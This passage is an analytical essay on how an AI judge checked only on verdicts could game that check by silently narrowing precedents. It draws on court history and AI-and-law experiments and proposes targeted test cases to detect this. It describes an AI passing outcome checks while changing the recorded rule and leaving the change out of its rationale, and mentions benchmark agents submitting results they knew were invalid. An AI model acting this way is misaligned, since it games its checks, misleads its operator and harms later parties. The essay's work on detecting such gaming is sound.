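A judge can also openly narrow a precedent whose reason is clear. It might write that the dog ruling rested on the animal's status alone, that this rule is too broad, and that it will apply the ruling only to dogs on leashes. In Levy's interview with Re, *Precedent's Unfulfilled Promise* (2019), Re urges courts to be more open about why they read precedents narrowly or broadly. He complains that judges sometimes claim to be simply following orders from above when they are doing complicated interpretive work.

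Narrowing a precedent openly doesn't satisfy everyone. The ABA Journal's *Dead Precedents* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint about a decision that declined to extend or overrule an earlier case. Scalia wanted the Court to either apply the precedent or repudiate it, and thought that leaving it weakened but in force helped nobody. Likewise, the passenger with the unleashed dog loses whether or not the AI judge announces that it is narrowing the precedent.

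Whether the judge announces that it has narrowed a ruling affects whether it is gaming the check. The operator runs the check to find out whether the AI judge still applies its rulings. If the judge reports that it has stopped applying one of them as recorded, the operator learns what the check was supposed to reveal and can reject the change. Even if it reports the change, the judge may still be exceeding its powers.

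The judge's report is only useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Writing "the dog was an assistance animal on a leash" in a rationale is not enough, even though anyone can see the leash. That sentence omits the fact that the recorded reason was different, and nobody reads the rationale under an outcome-only check. A useful report would set the recorded reason beside the new one, explain the difference, and go to the operator separately from the verdict.

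### Whether the judge has to mean it

Critics who accuse the Supreme Court of stealth overruling are usually objecting to its motive. Re quotes Friedman saying that stealth overruling is partly a question of motive, and Horwitz contrasts it with overruling by a court that doesn't notice what its decision implies. By that standard, a judge who honestly misread the dog ruling would not be guilty of stealth.

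Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming doesn't require a plan, so an AI judge that drifts into narrower reasons without one can also meet it. The passenger with the unleashed dog is equally badly off whether the judge planned the narrowing or drifted into it.

If intent is left out, a single honest misreading that happens to pass the check would count as gaming, which seems a harsh word for a mistake. Looking at many rulings together helps to separate mistakes from gaming. A judge that reads carelessly should sometimes make a reason too broad, for instance by dropping one of two facts that the court relied on, and sometimes too narrow. If nearly all of a judge's errors are too narrow, and they cluster in rulings whose broad reading would decide later cases against the side it favours, carelessness is a poor explanation. The pattern still wouldn't prove that the judge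 planned it, since training on cautious legal writing could also push a model towards narrow statements.

Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. If an AI judge narrows rulings because their reasons are badly worded, the operator can rewrite those reasons. If the judge recognises the recorded reason, works out that a narrower one will pass the check and leaves this out of its rationale, a clearer record won't help much, and the operator has grounds to distrust its other rationales. Some agents in *BAITBENCH* came close to this second behaviour by submitting results they had recognised as invalid, though they were doing machine-learning tasks, not deciding cases.

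### A judge that cannot overrule

Most of the debate about narrowing concerns the highest courts, which can overrule their own decisions. An AI judge with a fixed set of reference rulings is more like a lower court, because it cannot remove a ruling from the set and each of its new versions has to reproduce the same results.

*Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below* (Re, 2016) argues that lower courts, too, usually act legitimately when they narrow a precedent by reading it reasonably, even if a more persuasive reading is available. But they have fewer opportunities to do so than the Supreme Court, and Re's SCOTUSblog post adds that narrowing a clear precedent is generally no more legitimate than overruling it. Mullins reaches a similar conclusion by asking which courts have the power to narrow. So although Re and Mullins disagree about what top courts may do, both would give an AI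 judge without the power to overrule little or no room to narrow a clear reason.

Re's case for letting lower courts narrow precedent also depends on someone reading their reasons. Lower courts can update obsolete rules, and the Supreme Court can learn from their attempts and correct the bad ones. For example, some courts declined to apply a 1973 rule about searching arrested people to searches of their smartphones, and the Supreme Court later praised them for it. A fixed reference set can go out of date in the same way. If an AI judge narrows an obsolete ruling and the operator looks only at verdicts, the operator doesn't learn that the ruling is obsolete, and the old reason stays in the record. If the judge reported the problem instead, the operator could update the ruling without leaving the judge to decide for itself which rulings are out of date.

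Scale also makes unsupervised narrowing riskier. Re thinks the Supreme Court is unlikely to upset people's expectations by narrowing because it is a single body that hears only several dozen cases a year. An AI judge might decide thousands, so a narrower reason could affect many parties before one of them found a way to challenge it.

The outcome-only check also changes the incentives for overruling and narrowing. *What About the Precedent* cites the legal scholar Neil Duxbury's observation that judges who disagree with a precedent dwell on its facts more than one would expect if they were bound by its reasoning. The paper suggests that claiming a factual difference is easier than attacking the precedent's logic, since overruling is a rare and serious step. Human judges have reason to prefer narrowing because overruling can harm their reputation and the stability of the law. For an AI judge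 under an outcome-only check, overruling a reference ruling immediately lowers the score, but narrowing it does not. Training or selecting models on that score would therefore penalise open departures from the rulings but not narrowing.

### A working criterion

These points can be combined into a criterion that an operator could apply to a particular ruling. An AI judge's narrowing counts as gaming when all of the following are true:

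- The judge's verdict on the old facts matches the record.
- The operator has told the judge that recorded reasons bind it, and has not given it power to change them.
- The recorded reason is clear on the point that the judge changed.
- At least one possible later case has a required verdict under the recorded rulings and not under the judge's versions.
- The judge has not reported the change to someone who can reject it.

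This is stricter than the usual definition of specification gaming, which covers purposes the designer never stated. In the Lego example, nobody told the robot arm that the point was to stack the blocks. But experienced lawyers disagree about what a past ruling binds a judge to, so an operator who says nothing can't fairly assume that the judge knew what it intended. Later passengers still bear the loss, but the operator has to correct its instructions before it can blame the judge.

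In some cases, it is unclear whether the judge is gaming. When the judge accepts only certified dogs as assistance animals, the recorded reason names the category but doesn't define it. If the founding text or earlier rulings define the term, the judge has narrowed a clear reason. If they don't, it may have made a reasonable choice that some judge had to make eventually. The leash case is similarly unclear if the judge treats the missing leash as a new fact in the airline's favour and the operator has not said in advance which absences count.

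If the judgment relied on the leash but the record omits it, an AI judge that puts it back should report the discrepancy. But even an unreported correction is hard to call gaming, because the operator presumably wanted the record to match the judgment.

The hardest rationales to classify are ambiguous ones, which may also be the most common. For example, an AI judge might write that the passenger wins because "the dog was an assistance animal on a leash", without showing elsewhere whether the leash is a requirement or just description. Human judges often write sentences like this. To find out whether the AI judge has narrowed the ruling, the operator may have to give it a case about an unleashed assistance dog.

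## How courts and agencies behave when results or reasons are reviewed

Until 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated its own past decisions as binding, so, like an AI judge with a fixed set of reference rulings, it could not overrule them. Its handling of common employment, the doctrine that shielded employers from liability when one worker carelessly injured another, shows what judges did with a rule they had come to dislike but could not overrule.

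### Common employment

The doctrine began in 1837 with a servant hurt by an overloaded van, and some twenty years later the House of Lords gave a reason for it. According to Hansard's *Law Reform (Personal Injuries) Bill*, the official record of a 1947 parliamentary debate, Lord Cranworth reasoned that people who take a job alongside others know their colleagues may be careless, so the law must suppose that they agreed to bear that risk.

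Judges at first applied this rule broadly. In *Coldrick v Partridge, Jones, and Co, Ltd* (1909), a colliery worker died on the free train that his employer ran for the workforce, because a man repairing the railway had been negligent. The House of Lords held that the worker had accepted the risk, although his work was over for the day.

The change came in February 1939 with *Radcliffe v Ribble Motor Services Limited* (ICLR, 1939). Coaches belonging to one company had taken parties to the same destination and were returning to the garage when one driver negligently killed another. According to Hansard (1939), Lord Atkin said the doctrine was too well established for judges to overthrow. The Lords instead held that it did not cover these drivers, because the safety of one did not ordinarily depend on the skill of the other. A 1943 article in the Canadian Bar Review, *Social Security and Some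 Recent Developments in the Common Law*, said the Lords had felt unable to abolish the doctrine but had gone far in "paralyzing it".

The new line was hard to follow. A Glasgow bus conductress won her case in 1947 after another of the city's buses ran into hers, since any careless driver on the road could have done the same. The doctrine had applied in an earlier Glasgow case about two trams. Commercial Motor's *An Important Ruling on "Common Employment"* (1947) explained to bus operators that the cases differed because trams on the same rails cannot swerve, so each driver has a special interest in the other's skill. If the two buses had collided inside their garage, the conductress would probably have lost.

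None of this changed the old results. In 1947 the Lord Chancellor pointed out that the doctrine still applied to people working together on the same job, who were the most likely to injure one another. Parliament abolished it the following year.

This narrowing was done openly. An MP asked the government about the coach case within days of the judgment. Viscount Simon, who had sat in the ICLR's *Glasgow Corporation v Neilson* (1947) bus case, told the House of Lords that he and others had made "the most manful efforts" to cut the doctrine down as far as the law allowed. But the workers who stood to gain often never reached a court, so verdicts did not show the doctrine's full effect. The Attorney-General told the Commons, in Hansard's *Law Reform (Personal Injuries) Bill*, that although employers now rarely raised the defence at trial, its existence had kept a very large number of claims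 from being brought.

Mullins offers common employment as a real example of restrictive reinterpretation, but it is an imperfect one. In *Bartonshill Coal Company v Jane McGuire, Widow* (1858), Lord Chelmsford had already said that judges must ask whether the two workers were "fellow-labourers in the same common work". The judges of 1939 could therefore say they were enforcing an old condition, which puts them closer to Re's reasonable reading of an ambiguous precedent. The episode is good evidence that judges who cannot overrule a precedent will narrow it. It doesn't show much about whether they would hide the narrowing, because these judges had an approving audience and no reason to hide it.

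### The same case twice

The US Supreme Court came close to running an outcome-only check on itself in 2020, when it decided almost the same case for the second time in four years. In the first case, *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), it struck down Texas rules that, among other things, required doctors performing abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. As *Plurality Decisions and Prior Precedent* (Williams, 2022) explains, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) had already forbidden any "undue burden" on access to abortion, and the *Hellerstedt* majority held that courts must weigh a law's burdens against its benefits to decide whether the burden is undue.

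*June Medical v. Russo* later concerned a nearly identical law in Louisiana. Four Justices applied the weighing test and voted to strike the law down, while four dissented and rejected the test. Chief Justice John Roberts had dissented in *Hellerstedt* and still thought it wrong, but he voted to strike down the Louisiana law because courts must treat like cases alike. He did not adopt the weighing test, however. He read *Hellerstedt* as resting on the size of the burden alone and wrote that its discussion of benefits "was not necessary to its holding".

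Roberts voted for the same result as in the earlier case, which had similar facts. The change would show in a different case, such as a challenge to a law that puts a modest burden on patients and has no medical benefit. A court could strike that law down under the weighing test, while Roberts would uphold it unless the burden amounted to a substantial obstacle.

Much here depended on the word "necessary", which Tyler shows is loose. The Supreme Court has recently given four different accounts of what a case's holding is. Under one, it is any condition without which the result would have been different. Roberts could argue that the weighing was not such a condition, because the Texas rules would have been struck down for their burdens alone. Under another, the holding is every proposition on the court's route to its result, which includes the weighing. Dorf (1994) had warned in *Dicta and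 Article III* that too narrow a view of holdings lets judges evade precedents they cannot fairly distinguish. Williams thinks that is roughly what happened, since the *Hellerstedt* majority treated the weighing as part of the legal test.

Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that respect for precedent cannot demand allegiance to "a nonexistent ruling". Spindelman's *Embracing Casey* (2020) reports that commentators soon called the decision a Trojan Horse because it struck down an abortion restriction while preparing the way for future reversals. Dorf on Law's *Two Cheers for the Roberts Concurrence in the Judgment in June Medical* (2020) points out that Roberts could later narrow *Casey* in the same way, by treating it as a precedent only about laws that make women notify their husbands.

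Courts disagreed about whether the law had changed. When no single opinion has a majority, lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest ground that supports the judgment. Three federal appeals courts concluded that this was Roberts's opinion and stopped weighing benefits. A fourth, the Seventh Circuit, held that he and the four Justices who voted with him agreed only that *Hellerstedt* controlled essentially identical facts, so its test still bound lower courts. A district court in Maryland also declined to treat his opinion as binding, according to The Regulatory Review's *Abortion Restrictions After June Medical Services*. Williams sides with the Seventh Circuit, arguing that one Justice cannot undo what a majority decided and that the dissenters' agreement with Roberts doesn't count because they opposed the judgment. The Supreme Court ended the dispute in 2022 by overruling *Casey*.

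This history is relevant to an AI judge because the verdict alone did not show the reasoning that changed later decisions. The case came out exactly as its predecessor had, but three appeals courts changed the test they applied because of Roberts's reasons. They could do so only because he had published them. He also openly disagreed with the precedent, so the case is no evidence of concealment.

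### A precedent confined to its facts

Rice and Boeglin complain that American courts confine cases to their facts and overrule them interchangeably, with little regard for the differences.

*Bivens* has nearly been confined in this way. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents for damages after they searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. No statute provided for such a suit. The Court reasoned that when federal officers violate constitutional rights, judges can supply the usual remedy. Decades later, a less sympathetic Court began to treat any meaningful difference from *Bivens* and two cases that followed it as a reason to hesitate before allowing a suit.

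In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had come onto his property and thrown him to the ground. The Court refused to let him sue, partly because it considered border security a matter for Congress. Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but wrote that he struggled to see how the facts differed meaningfully from those of *Bivens*. The majority acknowledged that it would decide *Bivens* differently today but did not overrule it.

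A man in Bivens's exact position can presumably still sue, as the taxpayers in *Flast* could, but readers of the opinions could see how far courts had narrowed the precedent. Published narrowing of this kind is well documented because people can only write about cases that someone has noticed.

### What counts of citations and votes miss

Nobody has a good figure for how often judges narrow precedents. Re believes the Supreme Court narrows precedents far more often than it overrules them. *Precedent and Discretion* (2019) counts four cases in a single term that directly raised whether to overrule a precedent, and only two more that asked the Court to limit or narrow one. These counts are compatible with Re's view because they cover formal requests, and a judge can narrow a precedent without being asked.

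Political scientists often rely on citators, reference services whose editors read each new decision and label what it does to earlier ones, using terms such as "followed", "distinguished", "limited" and "overruled". Thomas Hansford and James Spriggs used these labels in *The Politics of Precedent on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2006) and found that the Court was more likely to treat a precedent negatively when the sitting Justices were ideologically distant from it. This evidence about motive fits the suspicion that judges cut back rulings they dislike.

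The labels depend on what the later court writes, however. Suppose a judge rules for a passenger "under the dog ruling, which protects assistance animals on a leash". An editor would probably record that the judge followed the dog ruling, although the judge has just narrowed it. The label "distinguished" also covers honest distinctions, so a count of negative treatments can be higher or lower than the actual number of narrowings.

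Counting votes has a different weakness, because it checks only outcomes. Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth (1996) studied Justices who had dissented from a precedent and then voted in later cases that it governed. They counted a Justice who switched to the side the precedent favoured as following it. Most Justices in their sample, as Re quotes them, did not "remotely display adherence to precedent". The design is clever because it looks only at Justices whose own views conflict with the precedent. But Roberts, who had dissented in *Hellerstedt*, would count as following it in *June Medical* because of his vote, whatever reasons he gave.

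Some narrowing leaves no public trace. Re cites a letter from Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, who wrote that he increasingly disagreed more with the language of his colleagues' opinions than with their results. He therefore felt obliged "to make distinctions that really do not stand up". In the published reports, those distinctions would look like any others. One letter can't show how common this is, but it shows that a conscientious judge did it knowingly, for reasons that had little to do with who won.

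Joshua Boston (2020) found that lower-court judges write more complex opinions when they diverge from the Supreme Court. They may want to make review harder, or departing from a precedent may simply take more explaining, and a measure of complexity cannot separate the two. An operator who flagged an AI judge's convoluted rationales would face the same problem. The operator could also miss some narrowed rules, because narrowing can take only three words, as when "assistance animal" becomes "assistance animal on a leash."

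### Review of judgments

The US Supreme Court said in *Black v. Cutter Laboratories* (1956) that it "reviews judgments, not statements in opinions", a standard formula in American appellate courts. A company had dismissed a worker, citing her membership of the Communist Party, and California's highest court had refused to enforce an arbitration award that gave her the job back. The California court's opinion contained broad statements that seemed to raise constitutional questions. The Supreme Court did not review those statements. It decided that the judgment rested on the state court's reading of an employment contract, and dismissed the case.

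The Justices had to read the state court's opinion closely to work out what the judgment rested on, so the formula isn't quite the outcome-only check it sounds like. It mainly stops people from appealing over reasoning that made no difference to the result, which saves courts a great deal of work.

Review of judgments also determines when someone can challenge a narrowed reason. If a judge rules for the passenger on the narrower ground that her assistance dog was leashed, she has won and ordinarily has nothing to appeal. The airline might appeal, but it is unlikely to argue that the ground was too narrow. The challenge has to wait until a passenger with an unleashed dog loses because of the leash requirement and can argue that it was never part of the law. Review of judgments therefore catches narrowing late, and only if that passenger can afford to appeal.

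An AI judge tested only on a fixed reference set doesn't get even this delayed correction, because the set doesn't include the later passenger's case.

### Review of reasons

Courts review government agencies more strictly, upholding a decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought shares during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders, saying that established judge-made rules about managers' duties required the refusal. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers offered a better argument based on its experience of reorganisations, but the Court would not consider it because the Commission had not relied on it when making the decision.

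The opinion contrasts this with appeals from lower courts, where a right result stands even if the judge gave a wrong reason. An appellate court can supply the correct legal ground because deciding questions of law is its job. In *Chenery*, Congress had given the decision to the Commission, and a court that invented a justification for the Commission's decision would have been making that decision itself.

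*Chenery* is the closer model for an operator who wants later parties to be able to rely on an AI judge's reasons. Under that model, a verdict would fail review if the recorded ground could have supported it but was not the judge's actual basis for it.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) went further by examining whether an agency's stated reason was its real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could support adding the question, but it sent the decision back because his stated reason was not the real one. The record showed that he had wanted the question from his first days in office and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The administration dropped the question the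 following month, when the deadline for printing the forms was imminent.

Applied to the dog ruling, the two kinds of review would catch different things.

| What the judge does with the leashed dog | Review of the judgment | Review of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds for the airline | Catches it | Catches it if the stated reason is inadequate |
| Finds for the passenger and openly requires a leash | Misses it | Catches it |
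| Finds for the passenger and writes "an assistance animal on a leash" | Misses it | May miss it, because the phrase is ambiguous |
| Gives the recorded reason but is really applying a leash requirement | Misses it | Misses it without evidence from outside the opinion |

The last row is the census case. The Secretary's memorandum did not reveal that his stated reason was insincere. The challengers had emails and other internal documents, some of which a court had ordered the government to hand over. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Courts seldom get to look behind the stated reasons for a decision in this way, and they almost never do so when the decision is another judge's.

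### Does reason review only teach better drafting?

The sequel to *Chenery* is the best argument that reviewing an agency's reasons can improve the explanation without changing the result. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for the managers, this time basing it on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson protested that the Court was approving the very order it had struck down four years earlier.

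Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) followed up cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of them. Courts send cases back for many kinds of error, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of bad reasons. It suggests, though, that agencies often fail to restore their original decisions, or choose not to.

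Reviewing reasons may change an AI judge's behavior less than an agency's. A new explanation takes an agency months of staff time and sometimes another round in court, and circumstances can change during the delay, as they did with the census. An AI judge can write a new rationale in seconds. If the only penalty for a poor rationale is having to write another, the AI judge may well learn which sentences satisfy the reviewer and go on deciding as before.

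Better drafting can still help if someone holds the judge to what it wrote. Suppose review pushes the AI judge to state the recorded reason in full: the passenger wins because the dog is an assistance animal, and the leash is irrelevant. If the judge then rules against the next passenger because her dog is off the leash, it contradicts its own words, and she can quote them. A reviewer who reads each rationale separately, without comparing it with the next verdict, would miss the contradiction.

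## Experiments where a system learned the right verdicts and the wrong rule

Courts and agencies publish reasons that a reviewer can compare with later decisions. A simple neural network outputs only a yes or a no, so a reviewer has to infer its rule from its answers. Researchers in AI and law have done this since 1993, and their method also suits an AI judge whose rationales nobody reads.

### An invented welfare benefit

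Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Claimants qualify only if they meet all six conditions:

1. They have reached pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. They paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. They are married to the patient.
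4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than 3,000 in capital.
6. They live within a set distance of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

Because Bench-Capon had written the rule himself, he could check whether a network had learned it. A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the claimants qualified. The program split the rest into six equal groups, made each group fail a different one of the rule's six conditions, and filled in the remaining facts at random. Three networks trained on these cases decided about 99% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

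He then tested the conditions separately. For age, he invented claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their ages from 0 to 100. Two of the networks awarded the benefit at almost any age. The third took some account of age and sex, but it let people qualify far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. All three networks ignored distance.

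The networks could score so well because a claimant with random facts who fails one condition usually fails others too. Suppose a network has learned only the marriage condition. It correctly rejects the 200 claimants designed to fail that condition. About half of the other 1,000 unqualified claimants are also unmarried, so it rejects them too, for a total of about 700 out of 1,200. By Bench-Capon's arithmetic, learning two conditions raises the total to 1,000, three to 1,125 and four to 1,175. A network that has learned four conditions but not the other two makes only 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases.

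When Bench-Capon used unqualified claimants who each failed exactly one condition, the networks' scores fell to between 72% and 77%. If half the claimants in that test qualified, as in the training data, a network that had learned four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%. The networks had probably learned some of those four imperfectly too.

The network that took some account of age had the lowest score on the ordinary test, so choosing the best scorer would have meant discarding it. Bench-Capon concluded that a network's success does not indicate whether its rationale is correct. He added that only someone who already knows the rule can notice a missing condition. The operator of an AI judge knows the rule, because each reference ruling comes with its recorded reason.

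The networks left out conditions, whereas narrowing adds them, but the tests failed for a similar reason. In the ordinary benefit cases, a claimant who was too young usually failed another condition too, so the verdict didn't show whether age mattered, just as the verdict in the dog ruling doesn't show whether the leash mattered. The networks wrote no reasons and followed no precedents, so the experiment shows a weakness in this kind of test but is little evidence of how often AI judges narrow rulings.

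### The replication

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added a much larger training set. They ran the whole process 50 times, from generating data to testing the networks. They also built separate tests for the age and distance conditions, and in each test every claimant met the other five conditions. The table gives the average scores for their simplest network.

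| Training cases | Ordinary test | Exactly one condition fails | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 with single failures | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 with single failures | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The larger networks did little better on the age condition. With 50,000 ordinary training cases, all three kinds scored about 99.8% on the ordinary test and 60 to 65% on the age test. Half the claimants in the distance test qualified, so a network that ignored distance would score 50%. The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored almost exactly that.

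Retraining on cases that failed only one condition helped a great deal, because a network must use every condition to classify those cases correctly. It also slightly lowered the ordinary score. With 2,400 training cases, an operator comparing ordinary scores would have preferred the network that scored 99.0% but had barely learned the age condition to the one that scored 96.1% and had largely learned it.

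Steging and colleagues then moved from an invented benefit to Dutch tort law, under which someone must repair damage if five conditions hold. One is imputability, which means roughly that the person is answerable for the act. Ten yes-or-no facts determine the outcome, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98 to 99% on a general test. On cases where the outcome depended only on imputability, their mean output was 0.875 when imputability was absent, instead of the correct 0.

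Steging and colleagues interpret this as a wrong answer in 87.5% of those cases, but their accuracy figures suggest a somewhat lower rate. The networks scored 91 to 94% on the whole imputability test, in which only 16 of the 128 cases lacked imputability, so they probably got between half and three quarters of those 16 wrong. Even at the lower rate, a general score near 99% hid that the networks had mostly failed to learn one of five legal requirements.

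The researchers turned this into a method with three steps:

1. Measure the system's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the law to design test cases that each target one part of the rule.
3. Compare the system's answers on those cases with the correct ones.

They compare the method to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. It works on any system that gives verdicts, since the tester doesn't have to look inside the system. The results can also guide retraining. The method doesn't specify how to construct the targeted test cases, so experts have to work that out for each area of law.

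### Changing one fact for a language model

These networks were tiny by current standards and received facts as lists of numbers. Researchers have since looked for the same weakness in language models that read cases as prose.

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines judgments that language models got right. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, while Bob kills Charlie with a shovel. A model correctly labelled Andy's offence as assault. The researchers hid phrases from the description in every possible combination and recorded how the model's score for "assault" changed. Part of the score came from the shovel and the death, which had nothing to do with what Andy did. Across their cases, more than half of the influences they extracted were unreasonable or plainly wrong as grounds for the judgment. However, an influence on the score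 may be too weak to change the verdict, and models don't usually read text with phrases hidden.

Editing the facts gives a more direct test. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) altered Chinese criminal cases in ways that should change the applicable law, for example by making an intentional act negligent or adding self-defence. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 0.74 for changing its answer when it should have and 0.69 for choosing the right statutes. A system that used the same model but checked its conclusions with a logic solver scored 0.84 and 0.77.

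The 0.74 is weaker evidence of legal understanding than it looks. The paper counts any change in the answer, including a change to another wrong answer. When the researchers instead added misleading material that should have made no difference, GPT-5.2 kept its original answer only about 6% of the time. A model that changes its answer so readily will often change it when it should, whether or not it has understood the legal point.

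An operator therefore needs to know how often an AI judge's verdict changes for no legal reason. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) measured this in *Cited but Not Consulted* and compared it with the effect of changing the legal question. They gave smaller, openly available models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether there had been a violation of the article on private and family life. When they kept the facts but asked about the article on torture instead, between 31% and 59% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. When they reworded the original question without changing its meaning, 14% to 23% changed. The models were therefore responding to the article as well as to the wording, although each figure rests on about 30 cases.

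An unchanged verdict in that experiment can be correct, because a state can violate both articles or neither. For a cleaner test, Sadhu and colleagues also selected cases in which the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. A model that follows the article in the question has to change its verdict on those cases.

The wording of edited cases can also reveal the answer. *PROSE* (2026) describes a procedure for turning cases that support a conviction into cases that don't. It bans phrases such as "not guilty" from the new facts and requires any claim of self-defence to fit the people and sequence of events already in the story. The same language model then reviews each case and sends failures back for rewriting. An operator who writes test cases about assistance dogs could use similar checks so that a judge can't recognise the right verdict from a stock sentence.

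None of these studies tests whether a model has narrowed a precedent. The Chinese cases involve statutes, and Chen, Cai and colleagues leave case law to future work. But the approach also applies to precedent, because the operator can use each recorded reason to decide which facts to change.

### Test cases for a narrowed ruling

In the factor model, the right test cases follow from the definitions. The derivation below applies those definitions and is not a published result.

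A narrower reason consists of the recorded reason and at least one more fact that helped the winner. The operator invents a case that contains only the recorded reason and all the facts that helped the loser. Under the recorded reason, the same side must win again, because the reason is present and no new fact opposes it. Under any narrower reason, the original ruling doesn't require that verdict, because the new case lacks whatever fact the judge added.

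For the dog ruling, this test case is Mullins's later dispute about an assistance dog that poses a safety risk and isn't on a leash. One case is enough, however many facts the judge might have added. In the earlier calculation with six helpful facts, the verdict had 62 possible reasons besides the recorded one. This test separates the recorded reason from 60 of them, including all 15 narrower ones. The other two are broader, since each relies on only one of the court's two facts.

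If the judge fails this test, the operator can find which fact it added by going back to the original facts and removing the extra ones one at a time. Suppose the dog in the reference ruling had also worn a muzzle and had its own ticket. The table shows what the ruling requires in four test cases, all involving an assistance dog that poses the same safety risk. "Either" means the ruling doesn't settle the case.

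| Test case | Recorded reason | Judge has added the leash | Judge has added the leash and the muzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leash, muzzle or ticket | Passenger | Either | Either |
| Muzzle and ticket, no leash | Passenger | Either | Either |
| Leash and ticket, no muzzle | Passenger | Passenger | Either |
| Leash and muzzle, no ticket | Passenger | Passenger | Passenger |

A ruling with four extra facts needs five test cases, one that removes all four facts and four that remove one each. The case that removes all four is useful even when the operator runs the others, because an AI judge might require a leash *or* a muzzle. The formal model doesn't allow that as a reason, but a written rationale easily could. That judge would have to find for the passenger whenever only one fact was missing, so the narrowing would show only when both were gone.

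To test a fact that varies by degree, the operator needs a series of cases, like Bench-Capon's claimants of different ages. In the tax example, the court said that 12 months abroad would have been enough, so the operator could keep the person's income at 60% and vary the stay from 12 months to 30. If the judge finds no change of residence for stays under 20 months, it is probably applying a stricter minimum than the court did.

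A judge can also narrow a term while repeating the recorded reason word for word, for example by accepting only certified dogs as assistance animals. A test case that calls the dog an assistance animal would not reveal this. The case has to describe the dog's training and work, state that it has no certificate, and leave the judge to classify it.

If the test case doesn't mention a leash, the judge may assume there was one. But describing the dog as running loose among the passengers adds a new fact in the airline's favour, so the judge can properly distinguish the ruling. The test also assumes that the mere absence of a leash doesn't count in the airline's favour. The operator should run a reworded version of the original case to avoid mistaking an unstable judge for one that has narrowed the ruling.

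### What the tests can miss

In the cleaner test in Sadhu and colleagues' study, a model that follows the law has to change its verdict. Narrowing a ruling only permits the opposite verdict, so an AI judge that has added the leash requirement may still find for the passenger in the test case because it thinks the airline behaved badly. A wrong verdict on a well-made test case is therefore stronger evidence of narrowing than a right verdict is of its absence.

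Repeating the test helps only to some extent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge with a narrowed rule uses the freedom this gives it to rule against one test passenger in five. One test would miss the narrowing 80% of the time, and ten independent tests would all miss it about 11% of the time. But the tests may not be independent. If the judge narrows rulings only to help airlines in expensive disputes, testing it on ten low-value disputes will reveal no more than testing it on one. The operator should include cases in which the judge would have most reason to use its freedom.

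Some facts are also hard to vary separately. In Dutch tort law, the breach of a statutory duty bears on both imputability and another of the five conditions, so Steging and colleagues could test imputability only in combinations of facts that also met the other condition. This isn't a problem when one fact always brings another with it. If no dog can get a certificate without training, a judge who adds a training requirement to a ruling about certified dogs hasn't excluded anyone. Facts that usually but not always occur together are harder to test, because a case that separates them may look so odd that the judge treats it differently for that reason.

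A judge may also learn the test questions themselves. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) point out that developers can train models on published questions, and a good score is then weak evidence that the model can answer similar questions it hasn't seen. They instead use a program to generate new puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. The program varies the names, the statements and the pattern of accusations, and computes the correct answer each time. An operator could generate disputes about animals on aircraft in a similar way.

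Changing the names and routes won't help if the judge recognises the type of case. *LexFlip* (2026), a test built from single-word edits such as replacing the French for "must" with the French for "may", warns that developers could tune a system to such edits without making it more sensitive to legal meaning in general. Retraining creates the same problem. Training on cases that remove the leash can teach an AI judge to apply the recorded reason, but its success on more cases of that type is then weaker evidence about its other rulings. The operator needs to keep some rulings, and some ways of varying them, out of training.

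### Would more verdict tests be enough?

An operator might reply that checking more verdicts would solve all these problems. If a few hundred verdicts don't reveal the judge's rule, a few hundred thousand should, and then nobody would need to read the judge's reasons.

This is correct when there are few enough possible cases. Steging and colleagues also trained networks on a larger set that covered all 1,024 possible tort cases, and the two simpler kinds of network decided every case correctly. If the ten facts in those cases are all that can matter, no later party could lose because of a hidden mistake in the rule. But Steging and colleagues note that someone who has every case could use a lookup table instead. With 30 yes-or-no facts there would be more than a billion possible cases, and real disputes don't come with a fixed list of facts.

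Unless every possible case is tested, the choice of cases matters more than their number. A larger ordinary test would only have measured the benefit networks' 99% score more precisely, because the added claimants would also have failed several conditions at once. Similarly, an operator could add thousands of rulings about leashed assistance dogs without learning whether the judge requires the leash.

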